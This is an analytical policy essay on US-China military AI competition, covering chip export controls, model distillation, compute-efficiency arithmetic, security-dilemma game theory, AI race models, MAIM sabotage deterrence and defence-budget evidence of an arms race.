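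The Chinese military no longer needs Llama, because Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models. The documented military uses involve these models, mainly DeepSeek's. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the PLA and the defence industry. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Norinco's sales presentation and the university's own figures are weak evidence of performance in war, but together with the procurement records they show military demand for DeepSeek's models.

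DeepSeek also shows how American chips can help the PLA even if the PLA never uses them. The company trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the version with slower links that the United States allowed Nvidia to sell to China until late 2023. It published the model's parameters, so military units could then run it on whatever hardware they had. Export controls are meant to separate civilian chip buyers from military ones, but a military can use an open-weight model that a civilian buyer trained.

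American closed models can help too, through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer opens accounts with the American company, asks its model a very large number of questions, and trains its own model on the answers and, where it can get them, the steps of reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The July 2026 report that Chinese defence researchers had trained military systems with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggests that the Chinese military uses similar methods directly.

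Distillation saves a developer much of the work of figuring out how to make a model good at a task, but the copy is usually less reliable on questions unlike those its makers asked the original. Training the copy still requires chips, and the American company can close the accounts used to query its model. CNBC reported that tighter limits on chip access, combined with action against distillation, could widen the gap between the leading American and Chinese models through 2027 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

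### The efficiency calculation

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* after *t* years.

The last column below converts this into hardware. It assumes a 100-day training run on H200s that each do about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, around 40 percent of their maximum speed on 16-bit numbers.

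| Time since the first model | Operations needed | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | about 29,000 |
| One year | 1.7×10^25 | about 4,800 |
| Two years | 2.8×10^24 | about 800 |

On these assumptions, the several Chinese internet companies that each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026 could reproduce a year-old 10^26-operation capability in less than two months. After two years, reproducing it would take about 800 chips, which is just over the 760-chip threshold in the new remote-access rule and too few for any plausible enforcement effort to keep from a state.

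The result depends on the sixfold figure, which is uncertain. At threefold a year, the requirement after two years would be 1.1×10^25 operations, or about 3,200 chips. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers learn the better methods as soon as American ones do. They may not, because the leading American companies now publish much less about how they train their models.

Chip controls can still keep a rival behind the newest models, because the leader uses the same improvements in methods to train better ones. Suppose American developers have six times the compute of Chinese developers, both know the same methods, and better methods multiply effective compute sixfold a year. If neither side adds compute, Chinese developers need one year to match today's American model. If both also increase their training compute fourfold a year, about the rate the research group Epoch AI measured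 for leading models up to 2024, their effective compute grows 24-fold a year. The lag is then ln 6 ÷ ln 24, or 0.56 years, just under seven months.

Epoch found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The close match with the estimate based on total compute is partly luck, because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much goes into one training run. Open-weight models have a similar lag in hacking, of four to seven months.

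Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that if the United States enforced its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, American compute in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms can use, up from six times. This is consistent with Grunewald's estimate, because halving China's compute would double the ratio. In the formula above, however, that doubling adds less than three months to the lag.

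Doubling the gap would have a larger effect on how much AI China can use at once. A better training method can be free to copy, but every running copy of a model needs hardware. An intelligence service that wants to read millions of intercepted messages a day, or keep tens of thousands of AI agents looking for software flaws, needs many chips no matter how little the model cost to train. Researchers also need many chips to test thousands of ideas for the next model. Controls probably have the most military effect on uses that take a whole data centre, and the least on a drone or a staff officer's chatbot.

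### Chinese chips

China's long-term answer is to make its own chips. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes them without ASML's most advanced machines, which China has never been able to buy. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei has also used chips made by TSMC. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made part in one of Huawei's Ascend processors. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any connection with Huawei. The November 2026 rule makes orders like this harder to place by narrowing the ways a factory can show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not meant for AI data centres.

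Rhodium expects Chinese chip production to matter more than American enforcement by 2030. Under strict controls, it projects an American lead in compute of 17 to one if Chinese factories do badly and five to one if they do well. Under a looser policy that lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies, the lead would be five to one if Chinese factories do badly and three to one if they do well.

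### China's own draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would require a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that its aims included preventing misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

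China would thus start controlling models just after the United States stopped trying to. This may be because China has less to gain from withholding hardware, since foreigners don't depend on Chinese AI chips. The draft looks like a weak way to keep AI from foreign armies, because it exempts open-weight releases, which anyone can already download. It would be more useful for stopping a Chinese company from moving its best unpublished work, or its computing methods, to another country. Like the American rules, it does not limit its own country's military.

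### Buying time or speeding China up

Supporters of tight controls say they give the United States more time. Rhodium describes Anthropic and many China hawks as arguing that America's lead in compute matters most for a limited period, because AI may soon do most of the work of building better AI. If that happens, a few months could decide who leads. They also argue that America can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, suggested in 2024 that the controls were hindering his company, telling a Chinese interviewer that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

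Huang and others respond that controls speed up the rival's progress. They argue that Chinese companies cut off from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which uses the revenue to develop better chips, while the United States loses both the sales and the influence of being the supplier. In his Senate statement, Huang said America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. He would profit from that, but analysts whom Tao quotes in the Global Times also expect tighter curbs to speed the move to domestic chips. That newspaper is run by the Chinese state and has its own reasons to tell Americans that sanctions backfire, though the analysts also admit that the curbs would restrict access to advanced computing.

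Huang's argument looks weaker after the events of 2026, when Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington had offered. Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, long before the controls, and evidently wanted one even when Nvidia's chips were available. Huang's supporters could reply that Beijing had already learned from the bans of 2022 and 2023 not to depend on American suppliers, and that a sale the next president might cancel could not undo that. Both could be true, so the H200 episode does more to weaken the case for selling chips than to show that the original bans were wise.

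The November rule may provide a better test. If controls slow China down, the Chinese lag should grow by a couple of months over 2027, Chinese companies should ration access to their models or raise prices, and Huawei's output should stay near what forecasters expected before the rule. If controls mainly speed China up, the lag should stay about the same while production at Huawei and SMIC rises well above those forecasts. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which will complicate the comparison because success would lengthen the lag too.

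To learn how export controls affect the PLA, researchers would need to repeat the procurement studies and count what share of its tenders specify Huawei hardware, how many chips each one seeks, and whether projects are late or cancelled for lack of them. Benchmarks and factory output cannot settle this part of the question. If the PLA were buying Chinese chips in the thousands, that would be evidence that the controls had pushed it to a domestic supplier in time to matter. Continued attempts to buy Nvidia chips three at a time would be harder to interpret, because the PLA might be short of compute or might simply not need much.

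## Why might states race when both would prefer limits?

American officials defend chip export controls as a way to keep AI weapons from a rival. Chinese officials may see the same controls as an attempt to keep China weak. The controls also give China another reason to make its own chips, which then worries American officials. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations make others feel less safe and arm in response, even if nobody wants a conflict.

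### The security dilemma

The standard account is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone, but states often can't protect themselves without threatening other states. Before 1914 Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet too, Britain's foreign secretary complained that it could lead to the conquest of Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked how much their own navy threatened Germany.

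Leaders who don't understand the dilemma make it worse. A government that is sure of its own peaceful intentions tends to assume its rivals are sure of them too, so it takes their alarm as a sign of hostile intent. Leaders can also trust a rival too much. In the 1930s the British treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they thought needless suspicion had helped cause the First World War.

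According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on two variables. One is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that destroying the other side's forces and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. The other is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. The two variables combine to give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
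|---|---|---|
| States can't tell the two postures apart | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and a crisis gives both sides a reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but all states can often be reasonably safe at once |
| States can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed, so states watch for warning signs | Doubly stable |

Europe before the First World War came close to the worst of these worlds, largely because its leaders wrongly believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly. In the war itself, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If leaders had known this beforehand, they could have dug in without threatening anyone. Leaders' beliefs about a new technology can therefore matter as much as its actual effects.

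### Applying both variables to AI

Jervis asks two questions about whether offence or defence has the advantage. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on offence. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or wait.

In hacking, the answer to the first question is unclear. The British tests showed that a new model can cheaply break into a hardened but unwatched network, but defenders can use similar models. The answer to the second is more worrying. An exploit loses its value once somebody patches the flaw, so an agency that has a good one and expects a conflict has a reason to use it early. Jervis also classes weapons that rely on surprise as almost always offensive, and most exploits rely on surprise.

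Nuclear weapons reduce the pressure to race. Neither nuclear power can stop the other's missiles, so attacking makes no sense, and Jervis treats this as equivalent to defence having the advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI will change this, because a state could never test a disarming strike under real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from any network, and other ways to deliver a bomb. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that a state might still attack because it wrongly believes its rival will soon be able to carry out such a strike.

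AI makes it hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, which is Jervis's other variable. The interwar Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". An observer may not even know that a general-purpose model is a weapon. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated, and often so alike in function, that inspectors with enough access to tell them apart would also see a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards to make military systems recognisable. Telling offence from defence is harder still, because an observer who knew that a hacking model belonged to an army would not know whether the army was looking for flaws to patch or to exploit.

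A few uses of AI are easier to recognise as defensive. When an agency reports a flaw and the manufacturer patches it, rivals who install the patch become safer too. A gun that shoots down drones attacking a base is also mostly defensive, though Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. But a state that buys a general-purpose model for logistics has also bought much of what it needs for target analysis and hacking. Its rivals have to plan for all of these uses, which puts much of military AI in or near the worst corner of the table.

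### A game with two states

A simple game shows how two states can end up with an outcome that neither wants. Suppose each must decide whether to restrain itself or build a new military AI system. Each prefers mutual restraint to a race, but would most like to be the only one with the system. The first number in each pair in the table is state A's payoff, and the second is state B's.

| | B restrains | B builds |
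|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would do better by breaking it.

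If the two states agree to hold back, one that secretly builds anyway has a probability *p* of being caught. If caught, it suffers a loss *L*, such as sanctions or the end of a valuable trade deal. Cheating is then worth 4 − *pL* on average, compared with 3 for holding back, so holding back is at least as good when *pL* is at least 1. If *L* is 2, the chance of detection must be at least 0.5, and if *L* is 4, it must be at least 0.25. If *L* is below 1, even certain detection won't deter cheating. The other state also has to catch the cheating before the new system has delivered most of its benefits.

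Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose the two states play the original game repeatedly, with no fixed end, and each can see what the other did. If one cheats, its rival builds in every later round. Cheating then brings 4 once and 1 in each later round, while restraint brings 3 every round. Restraint is worth it if a state gives each round at least a third of the weight it gives the one before. Jervis recommends splitting large bargains into small steps for this reason. But the prospect of lower payoffs in later rounds may not deter a state that thinks one breakthrough could settle the contest for good.

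### The stag hunt

In the original game, each state most prefers to build while the other does not. If the payoff for that drops from 4 to 2, mutual restraint becomes the best outcome for both. Jervis calls this changed game the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but one who expects the others to chase rabbits should do the same.

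Let *q* be the probability a state assigns to the other showing restraint. Restraint is worth 3*q* on average, and building is worth 2*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as building when *q* is at least 0.5. Two states that each think the other is 60 percent likely to hold back will both hold back. If each puts that chance at 40 percent, both will build, even though their preferences are the same.

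In the prisoner's dilemma with detection, the same calculation gives a minimum *q* of 1/(*pL*), if only a state that cheats on a restrained partner suffers the loss. With *L* = 2 and *p* = 0.5, a state has to be certain that its partner will show restraint. If detection is certain, a *q* of 0.5 is enough, as in the stag hunt. Inspection that barely deters cheating therefore works only between states that already trust each other completely, but better inspection can make up for a lot of missing trust.

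Building alone might be worth only 2 if winning the race is dangerous for the winner. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this is true of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every kind of mental work. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as people who want the United States to race usually assume, a race could provoke a war between great powers, end in AI that nobody controls, and undermine liberal democracy. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In the games in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adding shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could also create conditions for cooperation.

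The argument is much less convincing for the military AI that states use now. A program that ranks targets or sorts intercepted messages is very unlikely to escape human control, and an army will usually be pleased to have one when its rival doesn't. For systems like these, the payoff from being the only side to have them is probably closer to 4 than to 2. States could thus be in a prisoner's dilemma over most military AI and a stag hunt over the most powerful future systems, although both kinds of AI depend on the same companies and chips.

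### Which game do leaders think they are in?

Leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face, and the right policy depends on which game they are in. In a stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, so a state can do much to prevent a race by showing that it intends to hold back. The rival can take advantage of the same signal in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better by building no matter what the other does. Two states in a stag hunt will also race if each thinks the other sees a prisoner's dilemma, because each then expects the other to build.

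Leaders can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither did. The Pentagon's top AI officer made a similar omission in 2026 when he answered calls for a slowdown by rejecting "unilateral disarmament". That phrase covers the case in which America stops and China continues, but many people who want a slowdown are asking for both to stop.

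How much a state fears being out-built also matters. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought America's lead was large enough to survive a Soviet success, while supporters thought that coming second would almost certainly be a catastrophe. They disagreed largely about how bad it would be to be out-built, the outcome scored 0 in the table. If a state could reduce that harm, raising the score to 0.5, the trust it needed in the stag hunt would fall from one half to one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change would make no difference, because building would still be the better choice whether or not the other state built.

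If both sides come to see a race as the worst outcome, the game becomes what game theorists call Chicken. Suppose each state gets −1 if both build, while building alone still brings 4. A state that is sure its rival will build does better to hold back, getting 0 instead of −1. Each state therefore gains by convincing its rival that it will build no matter what. A leader who boasts about winning the AI race may be sincere or may be trying to make the other side give up, and the rival can't easily tell which.

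### "Racing to the precipice"

In the two-state game, each state only chooses whether to build, but real competitors also decide how many precautions to take. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how far competitors would cut safety to finish first. Much of the later work on AI races builds on their paper.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is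 as bad as a disaster.

The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

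Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 2, so capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
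| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More competitors usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. Less enmity always reduces the danger. When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk depends only on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so five companies with an enmity of 0.4 run the same risk as two national projects with an enmity of 1. A government that merged its AI companies to make the race safer would gain nothing if the merger raised enmity enough to offset the smaller number of teams.

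One surprising result is that a race can be safer when teams don't know their own position or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. If teams already know their own positions, learning their rivals' can make the race safer, but only when enmity is low and skill matters little.

This is not an argument against inspections, because the teams in the model have no agreement to check and use information only to decide how much risk to take. States that have agreed to limits also need information to know whether the other is keeping them. Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points the other way from the 2013 result. It models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make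 it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low but not when it is high. Sarah Kreps similarly argues in her chapter of the RAND collection that a long period of uncertainty about who has what is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter, thinks speed is itself the danger because it makes companies and countries careless. Kreps is mostly worried about states misjudging each other, and Brundage about accidents and misuse as well as war, so a policy that helps with one of these problems could make another worse.

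### What the model leaves out

The model makes strong assumptions. The first team to finish takes the whole prize, a disaster hurts everyone equally, every precaution slows a team down, and each team chooses its safety level once. All teams feel the same enmity towards each other, and none can spend money to become more capable. On the LessWrong forum page *ai arms race*, one commenter suggested that teams might need some kinds of safety to make their AI work at all, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. The first suggestion matters for military AI, because commanders want a targeting system that identifies tanks correctly and so have a reason to test for that whatever their rivals do. They have less reason to require human review, which protects civilians but can slow them down in battle.

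Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and developers who skip precautions move faster and save money but risk a setback that affects only them. That assumption fits a failed commercial product better than a disaster that affects everyone. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simplified race responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players in an experiment are a poor substitute for a defence ministry, but the result fits the model's finding that knowing one is behind encourages risk.

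The number of competitors is also uncertain. A survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counted 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the relevant number is much smaller, though it could rise if training becomes cheaper.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to stop a race without requiring rivals to trust each other. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They assumed that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. A threatened state would warn that it would sabotage the project, and the rival, expecting this, would hold back.

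One proposed example of a project worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A state that detected one would start with limited measures and escalate if they failed. It might secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the computers, and finally bomb the data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the most extreme steps could also include attacks on the chip supply chain.

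MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. In the game above, *L* is the loss from sabotage, and *p* is the chance that a rival finds the project and reaches it in time. Most objections are that *L* or *p* is too small to deter, or that attempting sabotage would start a war.

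In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can detect the right signs of a rival's progress. He points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better training method, and that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state might also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. If both sides expect such mistakes, each has a reason to strike first. Spying adds to the problem because an agent who learns how far a rival has got can also steal its methods.

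Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to hide underground, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign spies to see what is going on. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. They accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. Their reply is fairly convincing about finding large data centres, but less so about learning what the computers inside are doing, which a state that expects sabotage has more reason to hide.

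Even good intelligence is of limited use if nobody knows what threshold should trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research, argues that fully automated research is far too late a threshold. AI already speeds up AI research and will do so more each year, so a state could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. Setting an earlier threshold is difficult because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

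Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Ongoing talks could make the line clearer. But a country notices when a cyberattack shuts down its power grid, whereas no outside event marks the day when a rival's AI stops needing human researchers.

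A last objection is that sabotage may only delay a rival's AI project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Developers can restore a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. In the war games MIRI's writer had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. If sabotage only causes delay, a state that wants to stop its rival must threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also warned of premature attacks based on bad intelligence.

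Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as a form of self-defence. But they admit that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. Their plan would need to give such a country a better option than war, and the inspections they recommend would help only if the country believed the results.

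Jervis's work suggests a further weakness in MAIM. In the nuclear stand-off, cities were vulnerable but many of the missiles were not, so neither side had to fire quickly for fear of losing its weapons. Under MAIM, data centres must stay vulnerable. If a state also relied on them for its own hacking and defence, it would have a reason to use them before a rival destroyed them. Protecting the data centres doesn't solve this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, "a dangerously unstable situation".

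Others would rather make coming first less important. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. A state can start building resilience on its own and without threatening anyone, but as the games show, resilience reduces the need for trust only if both sides already prefer mutual restraint to winning.

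### Who gains from a race at home

Within each state, ministries, companies and politicians argue over what to do, and some benefit from a race even if the country as a whole does not. Jervis notes that status-quo powers find it especially hard to cooperate when pressure from a "military-industrial complex" makes weapons valuable for their own sake. Pressing domestic needs make cooperation easier, because they make each weapon seem more expensive.

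Military agencies gain budgets, staff and authority from a rival's progress. AI companies gain contracts and an argument against regulation that might slow them. MIRI says a government may let its companies keep developing AI because it fears that intervening would spoil its chance of winning. Legislators can bring spending to their districts, and few want an opponent to call them soft on China. Even the Senate committee that drafted limits on autonomous weapons urged the Pentagon to use more AI.

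These interests can be added to the game as a private benefit, *b*, that decision-makers get from building, whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, restraint now requires *q* to be at least (1 + *b*)/2. If *b* is 0.5, they must be 75 percent sure of the other side's restraint instead of 50 percent. If *b* is more than 1, they will build even if they are certain the other side won't, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In the game with detection, *pL* must be at least 1 + *b*, so with *L* = 2 and *b* = 0.5 the chance of detection has to rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Even that may be too low, because the loss falls on the whole country, and an agency or company that profits from building may bear only a small part of it.

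Domestic interests don't all favour a race. Nvidia wants to sell chips to both sides, while some of its largest American customers want to keep those chips from China. Vaynman and Volpe think companies could profit from helping to enforce limits if governments paid more for compliant systems and kept other companies out of the market. China's military and its suppliers also have reasons to want a larger AI budget, though outsiders see much less of their lobbying. Xi Jinping has no independent legislature to satisfy, but he relies on officers and state companies for information about what the Americans are doing.

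People who benefit from a race can be right about the threat, but their estimates need checking. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in long-range missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet strength than the other services. In June 1961, American intelligence put the number of operational Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. By September, better satellite photographs had lowered the estimate to 10 to 25. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they can't show what the models inside are doing.

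## Is there an AI arms race, and has it weakened regulation?

Politicians now talk confidently about an "AI arms race". In an arms race, two rivals expand their military forces faster than ordinary modernisation would require, each in response to the other's build-up.

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed criteria for identifying an arms race, which Scharre (2021) applied to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Wallace thought defence budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 percent, and sometimes 20 or 25, in an arms race. At least two countries' budgets must be growing this fast at once, and the countries must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies. The growth must also be caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic pressure. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, so a build-up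 that fails Wallace's test could still be an arms race by another definition.

### The money

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group had received $225.9 million the year before. Most of the 24,070 percent increase reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reflects a change in accounting. An official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" money for all unmanned efforts, including training and upkeep. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) puts the department's request for autonomous systems a year earlier at $13.4 billion, which is a fairer comparison. On that basis the request roughly quadrupled, though the new category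 also includes some logistics.

Congress may never provide most of the money. Only $1 billion was in the ordinary budget request, and the other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. In June, Senate appropriators already doubted that there would be another such bill for defence (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in October (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*). Emil Michael has suggested giving up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

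The American defence budget as a whole also passes Wallace's test only if it includes the money that depended on reconciliation. The full request of $1.5 trillion was 42 percent above the current budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Without the $350 billion from reconciliation, the increase falls to about 9 percent before inflation, below Wallace's threshold. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the committee's version as the largest annual defence budget in American history after inflation, but puts it at 3.22 percent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

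China's figures are harder to use. The consultancy Long Term Strategy Group estimates that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, up from a gap of about $3 billion in 2022, according to *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). The two countries therefore look comparable, as Wallace's definition requires, but the estimate covers ships and missiles as well as AI. The best-known figure for AI's share is from 2020. CSET found that about 1.9 percent of the PLA contracts made public between April and November that year involved AI or autonomy. Its newer work, including *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines thousands of requests for proposals, which show what the PLA wants but are a poor guide to how fast its spending is growing.

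Published budgets can omit much of the spending on military AI. The Pentagon buys most of its command software with operations and maintenance money, which also pays for training and repairs, so AI spending can rise or fall without a budget line that mentions it. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the Iran war drained those accounts and that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request in June contained no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey's company sells such software, but anyone can check the request.

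Budget figures also leave out classified programmes and private investment. When a company pays to train a model and an army buys access to it, the army's budget shows only the price of access. Drone budgets, by contrast, overstate AI spending, because much of the money buys motors, airframes and explosives.

### Who is reacting to whom?

Leaders in both the United States and China describe AI as a contest. Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's January 9 strategy memorandum that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" (Department of War, 2026). Xi Jinping told the Politburo in July that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). "Gradually" suggests less urgency than a race would, though statements like these are weak evidence of what either military is doing.

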